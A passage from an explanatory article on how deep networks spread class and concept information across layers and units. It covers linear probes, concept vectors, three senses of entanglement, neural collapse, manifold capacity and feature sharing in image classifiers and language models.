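# Entangled class information across network layers, and whether concepts can be defined precisely in deep networks

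## What are classes, layers, units and concepts in a trained network?

A deep neural network is a mathematical function that works in many simple steps, arranged in layers. Its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. An image classifier is a network that takes a photograph and returns a score for each category, or class, on a fixed list. People choose the list and the training procedure, but they do not choose what the layers between the photograph and the scores compute. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out what those layers compute. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

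In a trained classifier, many layers contribute to the score for "tiger", and the parts of each layer also contribute to the scores for other classes. This makes it hard to say what a "concept" inside a network is. Barez and colleagues trace the idea to work from 1986 in which Geoffrey Hinton and others discussed how a network can spread its representation of a concept over many elements. Modern attempts to look inside deep networks began with image classifiers. Most recent work concerns language models, which predict text, but image classifiers are easier to follow step by step.

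### From a photograph to a class score

ResNet-50 is a classifier with 50 layers of weights. It belongs to a family of networks that He, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft Research introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). It receives a photograph of a tiger as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, green and blue value, for a total of 150,528 numbers. No simple rule applied to those numbers picks out tigers. In a review of deep learning, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) give the example of the Samoyed, a white dog that resembles a wolf. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses can differ in almost every pixel, while a Samoyed and a wolf in the same pose against the same background can look nearly identical.

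Each layer uses elements called units to turn the numbers it receives into new numbers. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple non-linear function. In networks like this one, that function is usually the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero. In a convolutional layer, the main kind in image classifiers, each unit takes its inputs from a small patch of the layer below, and the same weights apply at every position in the picture. The outputs for all positions form a grid, called a feature map or channel. Because the same weights produce the whole grid, researchers often treat a channel as one unit.

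A layer's activation vector is the list of all its units' outputs for one input. If the layer has two units, the vector can be plotted as a point on paper. Distances and angles between such points are still meaningful when a layer has thousands of units and the points can't be drawn, and much of interpretability relies on this kind of geometry.

As the tiger image passes through ResNet-50, the grid shrinks and the number of channels grows. The first layer produces 64 channels of 112 by 112 positions. Four groups of layers follow, and their outputs measure 56 by 56 with 256 channels, 28 by 28 with 512, 14 by 14 with 1,024, and 7 by 7 with 2,048. Each group consists of three-layer blocks, and each block adds its result to its own input. What an early block computed can therefore travel onward alongside what later blocks add, which makes it harder to say which layer "has" a piece of information.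 LeCun and colleagues give the usual rough account, in which the layers respond first to edges, then to small arrangements of edges, then to parts of objects, and then to whole objects.

At the end, the network averages each of the 2,048 channels over its 49 positions. The last layer is linear and uses more than two million weights to compute 1,000 class scores. Each score is a weighted sum of all 2,048 averages plus a constant, so every average contributes to the score for "tiger" and to the 999 other scores. The softmax function then converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one and can be read as probabilities.

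### One error for all the weights

People define the classes. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the competition's organisers collected photographs from Flickr and other search engines and had annotators label them by hand. The organisers chose 1,000 categories, none of which contains another, and each photograph has one of these as its label. A photograph labelled "tiger" may also show grass, water and stripes, but it has no labels for them.

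He and colleagues trained their networks on 1.28 million of these photographs. The weights start out random, so the first scores are worthless. For each photograph, the training procedure computes an error, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. A network that spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 classes has an error of about 6.9, and one that gives the correct class 90 per cent has an error of about 0.1. Backpropagation then applies the chain rule of calculus from the output backwards to calculate how much the error would change if each weight rose slightly. Gradient descent uses this result to move every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. He and colleagues ran it on 256 photographs at a time for up to 600,000 steps, or about 120 passes through all the photographs.

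The error depends only on the output scores and has no term for any particular unit in the middle of the network. Training changes a weight in the first layer only because of that weight's effect, through all the later layers, on those scores. Alain and Bengio (2016) point out in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* that training therefore directly pushes only the last layer to make the classes separable, and that any separation in earlier layers is a by-product.

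### Directions, probes and concept vectors

An invented layer with only two units, A and B, is enough to show how information can sit in a combination of units. Suppose that four photographs produce these outputs:

| Photograph | A | B | A + B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Zebra | 1 | 3 | 4 | −2 |
| Lion | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Horse | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

Neither unit alone separates the striped animals from the plain ones. A is higher for the lion than for the zebra, and B is higher for the horse than for the tiger. The sum A + B does separate them, since it is 4 for both striped animals and 2 for both plain ones. A fixed weighted combination like this is called a direction because it corresponds to an arrow on a plot of A against B, along which the points spread out. A linear classifier consists of a direction and a threshold, for example "striped if A + B is above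 3". The difference A − B is another direction in the same layer, and a threshold of zero on it separates the two cats from the zebra and the horse. Both distinctions depend on both units, so no single unit stands for stripes, although the layer contains that information. Larger layers may hold more such directions than they have units by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition.

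To find directions in a real layer, researchers can train a probe on that layer's activation vectors. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that tests whether some piece of information can be read from the vectors. Training it does not change the network, and Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers placed at many points.

A concept vector is the direction a linear classifier learns when trained to separate the activation vectors of examples with some property from those of examples without it. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced the method in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) and used it to measure, for example, how strongly "striped" influences a network's score for "zebra".

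### How a concept differs from a class

"Tiger" is a class. People labelled photographs with it, one of the 1,000 output scores belongs to it, and the error rises when that score is too low on a photograph of a tiger. "Striped" has no labels or output score, and stripes affect the error only where they help to tell the classes apart. If the network does represent "striped", gradient descent produced that representation while reducing the classification error, and nobody chose where in the network it would be.

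In language models, the labels come from the text itself, since the correct answer at each point is the next piece of text. Parts of speech and sentence structure are like "striped" in that the model doesn't have to output them, but researchers have used probes to look for them in such models.

Classes and concepts differ most clearly at the output, where a label determines what the "tiger" score means. The label does not determine which units in the middle layers should carry information about tigers, so class information, like concept information, has no assigned place there. A researcher can still check any claim about a class against the labels, but for a concept someone has to supply the standard. Kim and colleagues let the user do this by choosing example pictures. In some of their experiments, 30 pictures from a search engine were enough. The colours, textures and other concepts they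 tested on two widely used classifiers were not among those networks' class labels.

Any set of photographs, even a random one, yields a concept vector. Kim and colleagues therefore train the vector many times, typically 500, against different sets of random photographs, and keep only the concepts whose measured influence on a class stays consistent. This removes vectors that are noise, but it does not establish that a surviving vector represents only "striped".

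A human word may also not match what the network uses. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, consider a network that recognises bedrooms partly by their lamps. The network might need only the lamp's light and not its body, in which case a lamp detector would detect something the network does not use.

### Three meanings of "entangled"

Researchers use the word "entangled" for three different conditions, and a network can show one of them without the others.

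Class entanglement is how much the activation vectors of different classes are mixed together in a layer. Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, measure it by imagining that each picture in a batch picks a neighbour at random, with near ones far more likely than distant ones. The measure is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the neighbour comes from the same class. It is low when the pictures closest to each picture share its class, even if a class forms several separate clusters.

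They applied it to the last block of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The lower layers of the block separated the classes early in training and later mixed them again, while the block's output layer kept separating them until the end of training. Frosst and colleagues suggest that the lower layers come to compute features that several classes share. If so, mixed classes are not a defect. In the two-unit layer, for example, the tiger and the zebra have the same value along A + B because that direction tracks stripes so well. Frosst and colleagues also trained networks with a reward for mixing the classes in the layers before the output. Average test accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 89.71 to 89.90 per cent over 100 runs, a very small gain, but one that counts against the idea that mixing does harm.

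Concepts are entangled when a direction or unit labelled with one concept also responds to another. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, give the example of a vector labelled "striped" that also encodes "red". Anyone who uses it to measure the influence of stripes on a class will unknowingly include the influence of red. Under their formal definition, a vector for one concept is entangled with a second concept if every example of the second scores higher along the vector than every non-example. Real data rarely separate this cleanly (the classifiers that produce these vectors typically reach 80 to 95 per cent accuracy), so in practice entanglement is a matter of degree.

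A concept vector can go wrong because of the examples used to find it. Suppose a researcher working with the two-unit layer takes the tiger as the only example of "striped" and the horse as the only example of "plain". The direction that separates these two most widely is 3A − B, which gives the tiger 8 and the horse −2. With a threshold halfway between them, at 3, the lion is wrongly classed as striped with a score of 6, and the zebra as plain with a score of 0. The examples caused this error, since the direction A + B in the same layer separates striped animals from plain ones cleanly. But a network may also store two concepts along nearly the same direction, and then better examples will not separate them. The researcher cannot tell from a faulty concept vector alone which of these is the cause.

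Entangled mechanisms are parts of a network's computation that should be independent but cannot be changed separately. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, illustrate this with an imagined image generator in which the units that change a person's hair colour also change the foliage in the background. They also describe "fracture", in which a network handles one concept through several disconnected pieces, each for a different context. Their evidence comes from small networks that each produce a single picture, and they present the extension to large models as a hypothesis.

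Entangled mechanisms concern the effects of interventions, while concept entanglement can be detected just by reading a layer's activations. A probe might read hair colour from a layer without error, yet changing the units it reads might still alter the trees.

All of this would matter less in the ideal network that Rudin and colleagues describe, where everything about "lamp" passes through one part of the network and everything about "airplane" through another. The statement that such a network has the concept "lamp" would refer to one part of it. Standard training does not guarantee that layout, and information about a concept can be scattered across a whole layer. If class information is spread over many layers and over units that each serve many classes, what could a precise statement such as "the network has the concept striped" refer to?

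## Where in a network is the information about a class?

A researcher can train a probe on each layer of a network to predict the class labels, then count its errors on new photographs. The error counts show how readable the classes are at each layer.

### Reading the class from every layer

Alain and Bengio made such a profile for a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet. At the output of each of its 16 blocks, they averaged every channel over all positions in the image and trained a linear classifier to predict the 1,000 classes from these averages.

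Given only the input, the probe had an error of 0.99 on validation photographs, hardly better than guessing. The error was 0.94 after the first block, 0.76 at the end of the second group of blocks, 0.51 at the end of the third and 0.31 after the last block. It rose between consecutive blocks only once, from 0.76 to 0.77. The largest single drop, from 0.51 to 0.41, was less than a sixth of the total drop, so the class emerges gradually rather than at any one block.

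Part of the improvement may come from the averaging, which gives the probe 256 numbers at the first block and 2,048 at the last, and discards where in the picture each channel responded. However, Alain and Bengio also probed Inception v3, another image classifier, using a fixed random subset of each layer's outputs instead of averages, and the class was again easier to read from the deeper layers.

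A low probe error at a layer does not show that training put the class information there. Alain and Bengio trained probes on a small, untrained network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The error was 8 per cent at the start of the network and fell to 2 per cent after layers with random weights. The largest drop came at the first ReLU.

### Less information, but easier to read

These results seem to conflict with the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory. If Y depends on X, and Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If X is the class label, Y the photograph and Z any layer's activation vector, the layer can't contain more information about the class than the photograph does. By this measure, all the class information is already in the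 pixels. Alain and Bengio give the example of a picture that may or may not contain a lion. Whether it does is at most one bit of information, and that bit is also in a printout of the image file's raw code, though nobody could find it there quickly enough to escape the lion.

Mutual information does not depend on how much computation it takes to extract an answer, whereas a linear probe can only compare a weighted sum with a threshold. Suppose a layer has one unit, whose output x is −1 or 1 for pictures of class A and 0 for pictures of class B. No threshold on x separates the classes. If the next layer has two ReLU units that compute max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0), their sum is 1 for class A and 0 for class B, so a threshold of one half separates them. A further layer that keeps only this sum loses the sign of x and so contains less information about the picture than the first layer, but a linear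 probe can read the class from it.

The ReLUs were essential because a linear step alone can't make classes linearly separable. A weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum of the original numbers. In *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) measure separability exactly. For a given class, they consider every linear cut that keeps all its examples on one side, and find the smallest number of examples from other classes left on that side. If that number is zero, the class is separable. They prove that a linear step, with or without a constant shift, doesn't change the number if it maps different points to different places. They also derive conditions under which the non-linear step that follows is guaranteed to lower it.

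Wei and colleagues tested this on a vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into patches and updates a vector for each patch through a stack of blocks. Each block contains a small feedforward network with a non-linear step. They trained a 12-block version to classify the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet. In the first block, they could certify only 7 classes as separable from all the others just before the non-linear step, but 177 immediately after it. From the third block on, the count was 177 both before and after the step. These counts are lower bounds because the search for a cut can miss one that exists.

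These figures come from the training pictures, where separability is easier to achieve. Even with random weights, the same network yielded certificates for 101 to 111 classes after the non-linear steps from the third block on. A layer with many units has so many possible cuts that some will fit a given set of pictures, whether or not they would work on new ones.

### How the classes draw apart

A probe's error measures whether classes can be told apart, but not how tightly each one clusters. He and Su (2023), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, use a measure that compares the spread within classes with the spread between them. One matrix, SSw, records how far activation vectors scatter around the mean of their own class. Another, SSb, records how far the class means scatter around the overall mean. Their "separation fuzziness" is

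D = Tr(SSw SSb⁺)

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix and ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the ordinary inverse, which SSb usually lacks. For a layer with a single unit, D is simply the variance within classes divided by the variance between them.

He and Su found that D shrinks by a roughly constant factor ρ at each layer, so that after l layers

D_l ≈ ρ^l D_0

In a 20-layer network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, ρ was 0.818, so each layer removed about 18 per cent of the remaining fuzziness. The fuzziness halved every 3.45 layers, and about 2 per cent of it was left by the last layer. Across nine networks of different depths and training methods, the correlation between the logarithm of D and the layer number was −0.997 or stronger.

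The law holds for training data, but only late in training. In the 20-layer network, it began to appear after about 100 passes through the data. With random weights, D can rise from layer to layer, and early in training the lower layers improve faster than the upper ones. He and Su also found the pattern in residual networks such as ResNet when they measured D once per block.

At the last layer before the class scores, this process can end in a very regular arrangement called neural collapse. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 networks from three families on seven image collections, and continued long after the training error had practically reached zero. They describe four changes:

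- The activation vectors of each class converge on their class mean.
- The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and point as far away from one another as possible.
- The weights that compute each class score line up with that class's mean.
- The network comes to choose whichever class has the nearest mean.

With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class means approaches −1/(C − 1). The limiting angle is 120 degrees for three classes, about 96 degrees for ten, and barely above 90 degrees for 1,000. If collapse were complete, "the last layer represents tiger" would have a precise meaning, because every training photograph of a tiger would produce the same point in that layer.

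On hard tasks the collapse is far from complete. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) notes that Papyan and colleagues measured a ratio of within-class to between-class variance of around 0.0001 on MNIST but above 1 on a reduced version of ImageNet. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) reports that other researchers have also found collapse in intermediate layers, but in a weaker form. The theory fits language models poorly. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists conditions for collapse that include training past zero error and labels without noise, so that nearly identical activation vectors belong to the same class. Text violates the second condition because the same words can continue in several ways.

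Some of this behaviour has a mathematical explanation in deep linear networks, which have many layers but no non-linear steps. *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that in these networks the ratio of the spread within classes to the spread between them shrinks geometrically with depth, while the separation between the directions of the class means grows linearly. The proof assumes nearly orthogonal inputs and weights of a special form that gradient descent tends to favour. *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) also derives a geometric law, in which the total compression depends mainly on the ratio of the network's depth to its width.

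Linear layers can't make inseparable classes separable, so these proofs can only describe how classes that are already linearly separable become tighter. An experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that ordinary networks separate and compress classes at different depths. They trained an eight-layer ReLU network on CIFAR-10, and a hybrid with three ReLU layers followed by five linear ones. In both, the early layers made the training images almost linearly separable, and the later layers compressed each class. So on training data, fuzziness can keep falling through layers where a probe's accuracy has almost no room to improve.

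### How many classes a layer can hold apart

Manifold capacity measures how many classes per unit a layer can keep separable. In *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020) call the set of all activation vectors of one class an object manifold. A layer of N units with P classes has a load of α = P/N. When P and N are large and the classes are divided at random into two groups, the chance that a single linear cut can separate the groups drops sharply from nearly one to nearly zero at a critical load, α_c. This critical load is the layer's capacity.

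If every class is a single point, the capacity is 2, so a layer of 1,000 units can handle 2,000 classes. If each class consists of M points with nothing in common, the capacity falls to 2/M, and with 100 points per class the same layer can handle only 20. Real classes lie in between. Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, give an approximate formula for clouds that extend in many directions:

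α_c ≈ (1 + 1/R²)/d

R is the radius of a class's cloud relative to the distance between the clouds' centres, and d is roughly the number of directions in which the cloud extends.

Cohen and colleagues measured these quantities in AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, using 50 classes at a time. The dimension fell from above 80 in the early layers to about 20 in the last layer before the class scores. The radius fell from above 1.4 in the pixels to 0.8 in that same last layer. In the formula, a dimension of 80 and a radius of 1.4 give a capacity of about 0.019, while 20 and 0.8 give 0.128, almost seven times as much. An untrained AlexNet showed very little improvement across its layers, and the trained network showed none when Cohen and colleagues shuffled the pictures among the classes. The results are better evidence of learning than a low probe error alone, because these two comparisons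 account for what the architecture and the finite number of pictures contribute.

Most of the rise came in the last layers. Li and colleagues report the same for ResNets, where radius and dimension change gradually through most of the network and steeply near the end. This looks different from the even progress He and Su found, but the two findings may be partly compatible. Capacity depends on 1/R², where R is the radius, so if the radius shrinks by the same factor at every layer, capacity rises by a larger amount at each one.

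### Layers that keep the classes mixed

The soft nearest neighbour loss, which Frosst and colleagues use to measure class entanglement, depends on which pictures lie close together. For picture i, the probability that its randomly picked neighbour shares its class is

p_i = (sum of e^(−d_ij²/T) over pictures j of the same class) / (sum of e^(−d_ik²/T) over all other pictures k)

Here d_ij is the distance between the activation vectors of pictures i and j, and the loss is the average of −log p_i. The temperature T sets how quickly a neighbour's influence fades with distance, so at a low temperature only the nearest pictures matter. To avoid choosing T arbitrarily, Frosst and colleagues use the value that gives the lowest loss.

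The renewed mixing they found inside the last block of their ResNet does not contradict He and Su's law, because in residual networks the law compares the output of one block with the output of the next. The layers inside a block can mix classes as long as the block's output separates them.

Rewarding such mixing during training, which slightly raised test accuracy on CIFAR-10, also raised it on three other image collections:

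| Images | Ordinary training | Training that rewards mixing |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (average of 4 runs) | 98.82% | 99.16% |
| Fashion-MNIST (average of 4 runs) | 90.25% | 91.06% |
| SVHN, photographed house numbers (best run) | 87.63% | 88.81% |
| CIFAR-10 (average of 100 runs) | 89.71% | 89.90% |

An automatic search over 64 training runs on CIFAR-10 could either reward or penalize mixing, and it also arrived at a strong reward. However, Frosst and colleagues deliberately left out other standard ways of preventing overfitting, so the results do not show whether mixing would still help when those methods are used.

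Schilling, Metzner and colleagues (2019), in *How deep is deep enough?*, measured how class separation changes with depth in fully connected networks, where every unit takes input from every unit in the layer below. Their measure puts all units on the same scale, then compares average distances within classes with average distances between them. On MNIST, separation improved from the first layer. On Fashion-MNIST it did not improve over the first two layers, and on CIFAR-10 over the first five, sometimes getting worse before it improved quickly. They suggest that complex images need preparatory steps that recombine the data before the classes can separate. Unlike He and Su, they measured separation on test images, so the two studies do not directly conflict, but we can't assume that separation improves at a constant rate across layers.

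Classes can also separate and then mix again during training. Ciceri, Cassani and colleagues (*Inversion dynamics of class manifolds in deep learning reveals tradeoffs underlying generalization*, 2024) trained a two-layer network on 8,192 MNIST digits divided into two classes, and tracked the radius of each class's cloud and the distance between their centres. For about the first 12 to 15 passes through the data, the clouds shrank and moved apart. They then slowly expanded and drifted back towards each other, but never became as mixed as before training.

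Ciceri and colleagues traced the expansion to a minority of difficult digits, the 800 or so that the network still misclassified at the turning point, and called them "stragglers". When they retrained the network without these digits, the clouds no longer expanded, whereas removing the same number of random digits made no appreciable difference. The expansion also disappeared when they assigned the labels at random. They think the network first separates the easy majority, then loses some of that separation in order to classify the stragglers correctly. Leaving out the stragglers also reduced accuracy on new digits more than leaving out random ones did, so the later mixing seems to accompany useful learning.

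### Why the measures can disagree

Whether two classes count as "separated" depends on the measure. Suppose a layer has two units and places class A in a row at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0), and class B in a parallel row at (0, 0.1), (1, 0.1) and (2, 0.1). A threshold of 0.05 on the second unit separates the classes perfectly, and He and Su's fuzziness is zero, because the points within a class vary only along the first unit and the class means differ only along the second. Yet every point's nearest neighbour is 0.1 away and belongs to the other class, while the nearest point of its own class is 1 away.

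The classes are therefore thoroughly mixed as measured by the soft nearest neighbour loss. A neighbour picked without regard to distance would share a point's class 40 per cent of the time. When the choice is weighted by distance, as in the loss, the probability at a temperature of 1 is only about 22 per cent for the points at the ends of the rows and 30 per cent for those in the middle. No temperature raises it above 40 per cent.

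If the next layer divides the first unit's output by 100, each row shrinks to a tight cluster, and every point's nearest neighbour is now in the same class. This step is linear and merges no points, so a linear probe can read the same information before and after it. A fall in neighbour-based mixing from one layer to the next may therefore reflect only a change of scale.

It is just as easy to construct the opposite disagreement, where the classes are well separated by the neighbour measure and poorly separated by the probe. In the earlier example with one unit, the unit's value was −1 or 1 for pictures in class A and 0 for pictures in class B. With several pictures at each of these values, every picture's nearest neighbours share its class. But if class A is split evenly between −1 and 1 and the two classes are equally large, the best linear threshold gets a quarter of the pictures wrong.

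So the statement that a class "becomes separate at layer 10" is incomplete without a measure of separation and a set of pictures, since training and test data can give different answers.

### What changes in transformers

In transformers, the layer that is easiest to read is often not the last. In *The Confusion is Real*, Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues (2026) repeated Alain and Bengio's method on a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, both trained on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100. In the ResNet, separability increased with depth and with training, as expected. In the transformer, separability rose in all the probed blocks early in training, then fell somewhat in the early blocks while it kept rising in the later ones. The same pattern appeared in transformers with 4, 8 and 12 blocks, and on Tiny ImageNet.

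Fröhlich and colleagues also looked at which classes the probes confused, which a single error rate doesn't show. In the second layer group of the ResNet, probes often mistook flatfish for men, but not men for flatfish. Many of the flatfish photographs show anglers holding up their catch. An early layer may therefore contain enough information to distinguish people from other things, but not enough to distinguish a man from a fish he is holding.

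The task a transformer was trained on also affects which layers its classes can be read from. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026) compared probes for texture classes at an early, a middle and a deep layer of several vision models. Accuracy peaked in the middle layer of iGPT, which is trained to reproduce images without class labels, and in the deep layer of the others. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) found that in an 18-layer language model, information related to retrieving an earlier item from the text was typically easiest to read at intermediate layers and harder to read in later ones. The paper suggests that later layers mix it with other signals.

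*Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) tested pretrained vision transformers on a range of classification tasks. It found that a mismatch between the images a model learned from and the images it is tested on makes class information harder to read from the final layers, while intermediate layers are more robust.

In a transformer, the amount of class information also depends on the place within a layer. Researchers usually probe the residual stream, the running vector to which each block adds its results. When the mismatch was large, the same study found more class information in the feedforward network, just after its non-linear step. With almost no mismatch, the best place was the normalised input to that network. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) extends the comparison to language models. Choosing the layer and the place within it together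 gave substantially larger gains than choosing only the best layer of the residual stream.

### What a probe cannot show

A probe may succeed because of what it learned in its own training. If it has many adjustable weights, it can learn a task from almost any input in which the examples differ. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials, rather than to thermometers, as Alain and Bengio did.

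Hewitt and Liang's remedy is a control task. Suppose a probe predicts parts of speech from a language model's activations. For the control, the researcher gives every distinct word a random tag, so that "cat" might always count as a verb, and trains the same kind of probe on these tags. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control. A probe that scores 95 per cent on the real task and 90 on the control is good at memorising words, so its high score on the real task is weak evidence that the layer encodes grammar. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for parts of speech were more selective than probes with hidden layers, at similar accuracy.

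*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this test's assumption that success on a control task comes from the probe alone. Its probe, which works by prompting the language model, scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real tags. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test had pointed to the opposite conclusion. A layer that records which word is present already contains the information needed to look up a random tag, so the layer may account for some of the probe's success.

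More recent work uses a control to test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activation vectors from a model's step-by-step reasoning lead to success when inserted into another run. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among vectors from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, so they must have been detecting something besides position. The average margin was 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

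No control of this kind can show that the network uses the information. Suppose one unit in a middle layer responds only to tigers, but all the weights leading out of it are zero. A probe could identify tigers perfectly from that layer, yet removing the unit would not change any class score. *Responses Fall Short of Understanding* (2026) examines a less extreme case in models that answer questions about documents. It uses probes trained at every layer to detect the information needed for an answer, and reports a gap between what the probes detect and what the models answer.

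Researchers can come closer to the network's own computation by using its final classifier instead of a new probe. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) applies a vision transformer's output layer to the vectors of intermediate blocks and records the block at which the correct class first gets the highest score. This method trains nothing new, so it can't learn the task by itself. But it can miss information that an earlier block holds in a different form, which later blocks will convert. It also only reads the activations. To establish that the network relies on them, researchers need to change them and measure the effect on its output.

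## Why does training spread class information instead of storing it in one place?

Researchers have proposed several causes for the spread of class information over many layers and shared units. These causes are compatible, but some have much stronger evidence than others.

### The error leaves the arrangement open

The training error depends only on the output scores, so two networks that always give the same scores have the same error, whatever happens in their middle layers. In the two-unit layer with the tiger, zebra, lion and horse, suppose the next layer computes the weighted sum uA + vB. We can replace the two units with S = A + B, which tracks stripes, and D = A − B, which tracks cats. If the next layer's weights change from u and v to (u + v)/2 and (u − v)/2, its sum stays the same for every photograph. The error therefore stays the same too, even though only the new layer has a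 unit for stripes.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that this works for any invertible linear transformation, as long as the following weights apply its inverse. It works fully only when there is no non-linear step in between, as with the word vectors in a language model. A ReLU acts on each unit separately and would turn the zebra's D of −2 into zero. Such a step may encourage features to line up with single units, but minimizing the error does not require them to.

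Wu (2025), in *Insights on Galaxy Evolution from Interpretable Sparse Feature Networks*, trained an 18-layer ResNet to estimate the abundance of heavy elements in a galaxy's gas from a picture of the galaxy. Just before the last layer, an added step kept the four strongest of 512 features for each picture and set the rest to zero. The typical error was 0.086 dex (one dex is a factor of ten), close to the 0.085 of an ordinary convolutional network in earlier work. With only the two most frequently active features, the error was 0.087.

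Wu also took an ordinary network and tried to estimate the same quantity from the few directions along which its activation vectors varied most. The top two directions gave an error of 0.175, and the top eight gave 0.092. The ordinary network has a direction for the answer, since its last layer computes the estimate as one weighted sum of all 512 features. But it distributes the information very differently from the restricted network, even though the two networks have almost the same error. Wu's task outputs a single number, and a classifier with 1,000 classes might lose more accuracy under such a restriction.

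This freedom explains why training can spread information, but not why it does.

### Classes share parts

A network that kept everything about tigers apart from everything about zebras would have to learn edges, fur and stripes twice. If it learns them once, photographs of both animals help train the same units. Earlier layers also have to represent some of this information before later layers can represent the class, because one weighted sum and one threshold can compute only simple functions.

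*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) illustrates this limit with strings made from w or l, then i or e, then g or r. Only "wig" and "leg" are words. Suppose each letter has a unit, and a decision unit adds up one weight for each letter present. The totals for "wig" and "leg" have the same sum as the totals for "weg" and "lig", because the two pairs use the same letters. The two words therefore can't both be above a threshold while the two non-words are below it. Intermediate units for combinations such as "wi" and "le" solve the problem. Information about "wig" then lies in two layers, and each letter unit serves several strings.

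*Architecture Disentanglement for Deep Neural Networks* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2020) measures such sharing in real classifiers by extracting a separate sub-network for each class. Its method, neural architecture disentanglement, leaves the trained weights unchanged and gives every feature map a multiplier between 0 and 1. For one class at a time, it adjusts the multipliers to keep the network's score for that class high and each layer's output close to the original, while making the multipliers as small as possible. It then keeps the feature maps whose final multipliers are above 0.5.

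Hu and colleagues compared these sub-networks by dividing the number of feature maps that two classes share by the number that either one uses. In VGG16, a classifier whose layers simply follow one another, the overlap was above roughly 90 per cent in the first seven layers and lower in later ones. These are the averages over all layers for ImageNet:

| Network | Correct class and a class the network mistook it for | Correct class and the remaining classes |
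|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 78.6% | 73.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 59.4% | 57.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | 53.4% | 51.4% |
| DARTS-Net | 60.0% | 53.0% |

An overlap of 57 per cent means that two sub-networks of equal size have about 73 per cent of their feature maps in common. Two random selections of 73 per cent of the feature maps would overlap just as much, so the averages alone don't show that classes share feature maps because they look alike. The difference between the columns is better evidence of that, though it is only 2 to 7 percentage points. The individual matches also make sense, since the sub-networks most similar to the one for the bulbul, a songbird, belonged to the coucal, the robin and the jay.

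The sub-networks classified their own class more accurately than the full networks did, but a sub-network for goldfish might do so by labeling every picture "goldfish". Hu and colleagues therefore pasted four photographs together and checked how much of the strongest activity fell on the right one. In VGG16 this share began to rise at the eighth layer and was highest in the last two. In ResNet-50 it peaked at the 16th layer, well before the end, and in DenseNet-121, which has the densest connections between non-adjacent layers, it was never high. They conclude that skip connections, which carry a layer's result past the layers that follow, spread class information over the whole network. The four networks differ in other ways, so the comparison makes their explanation plausible but doesn't isolate the cause.

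Language models also use many of the same units for different classes. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) selected the most active 30 per cent of units in GPT-2, an early language model, for each class in several text collections. For the two classes of IMDB, a collection of film reviews, the selections overlapped by more than 60 per cent. However, a unit that is active for almost any English text would appear in both selections without carrying information about either class.

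Direct measurements support feature sharing more strongly than any other cause, at least for early layers. Feature sharing also fits the small gains in accuracy that Frosst and colleagues obtained by rewarding networks for mixing classes. But it most naturally explains sharing between similar things.

### Combinations hold more than separate units

Hinton and colleagues call a representation local if each thing has its own unit. In a distributed representation, each thing corresponds to a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many things.

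A layer of n units that can only be on or off can represent n things if each unit stands for one thing, but 2ⁿ things if each combination of on and off units stands for one. Ten units used individually can represent only ten things, but they have 1,024 combinations, enough to give each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes its own.

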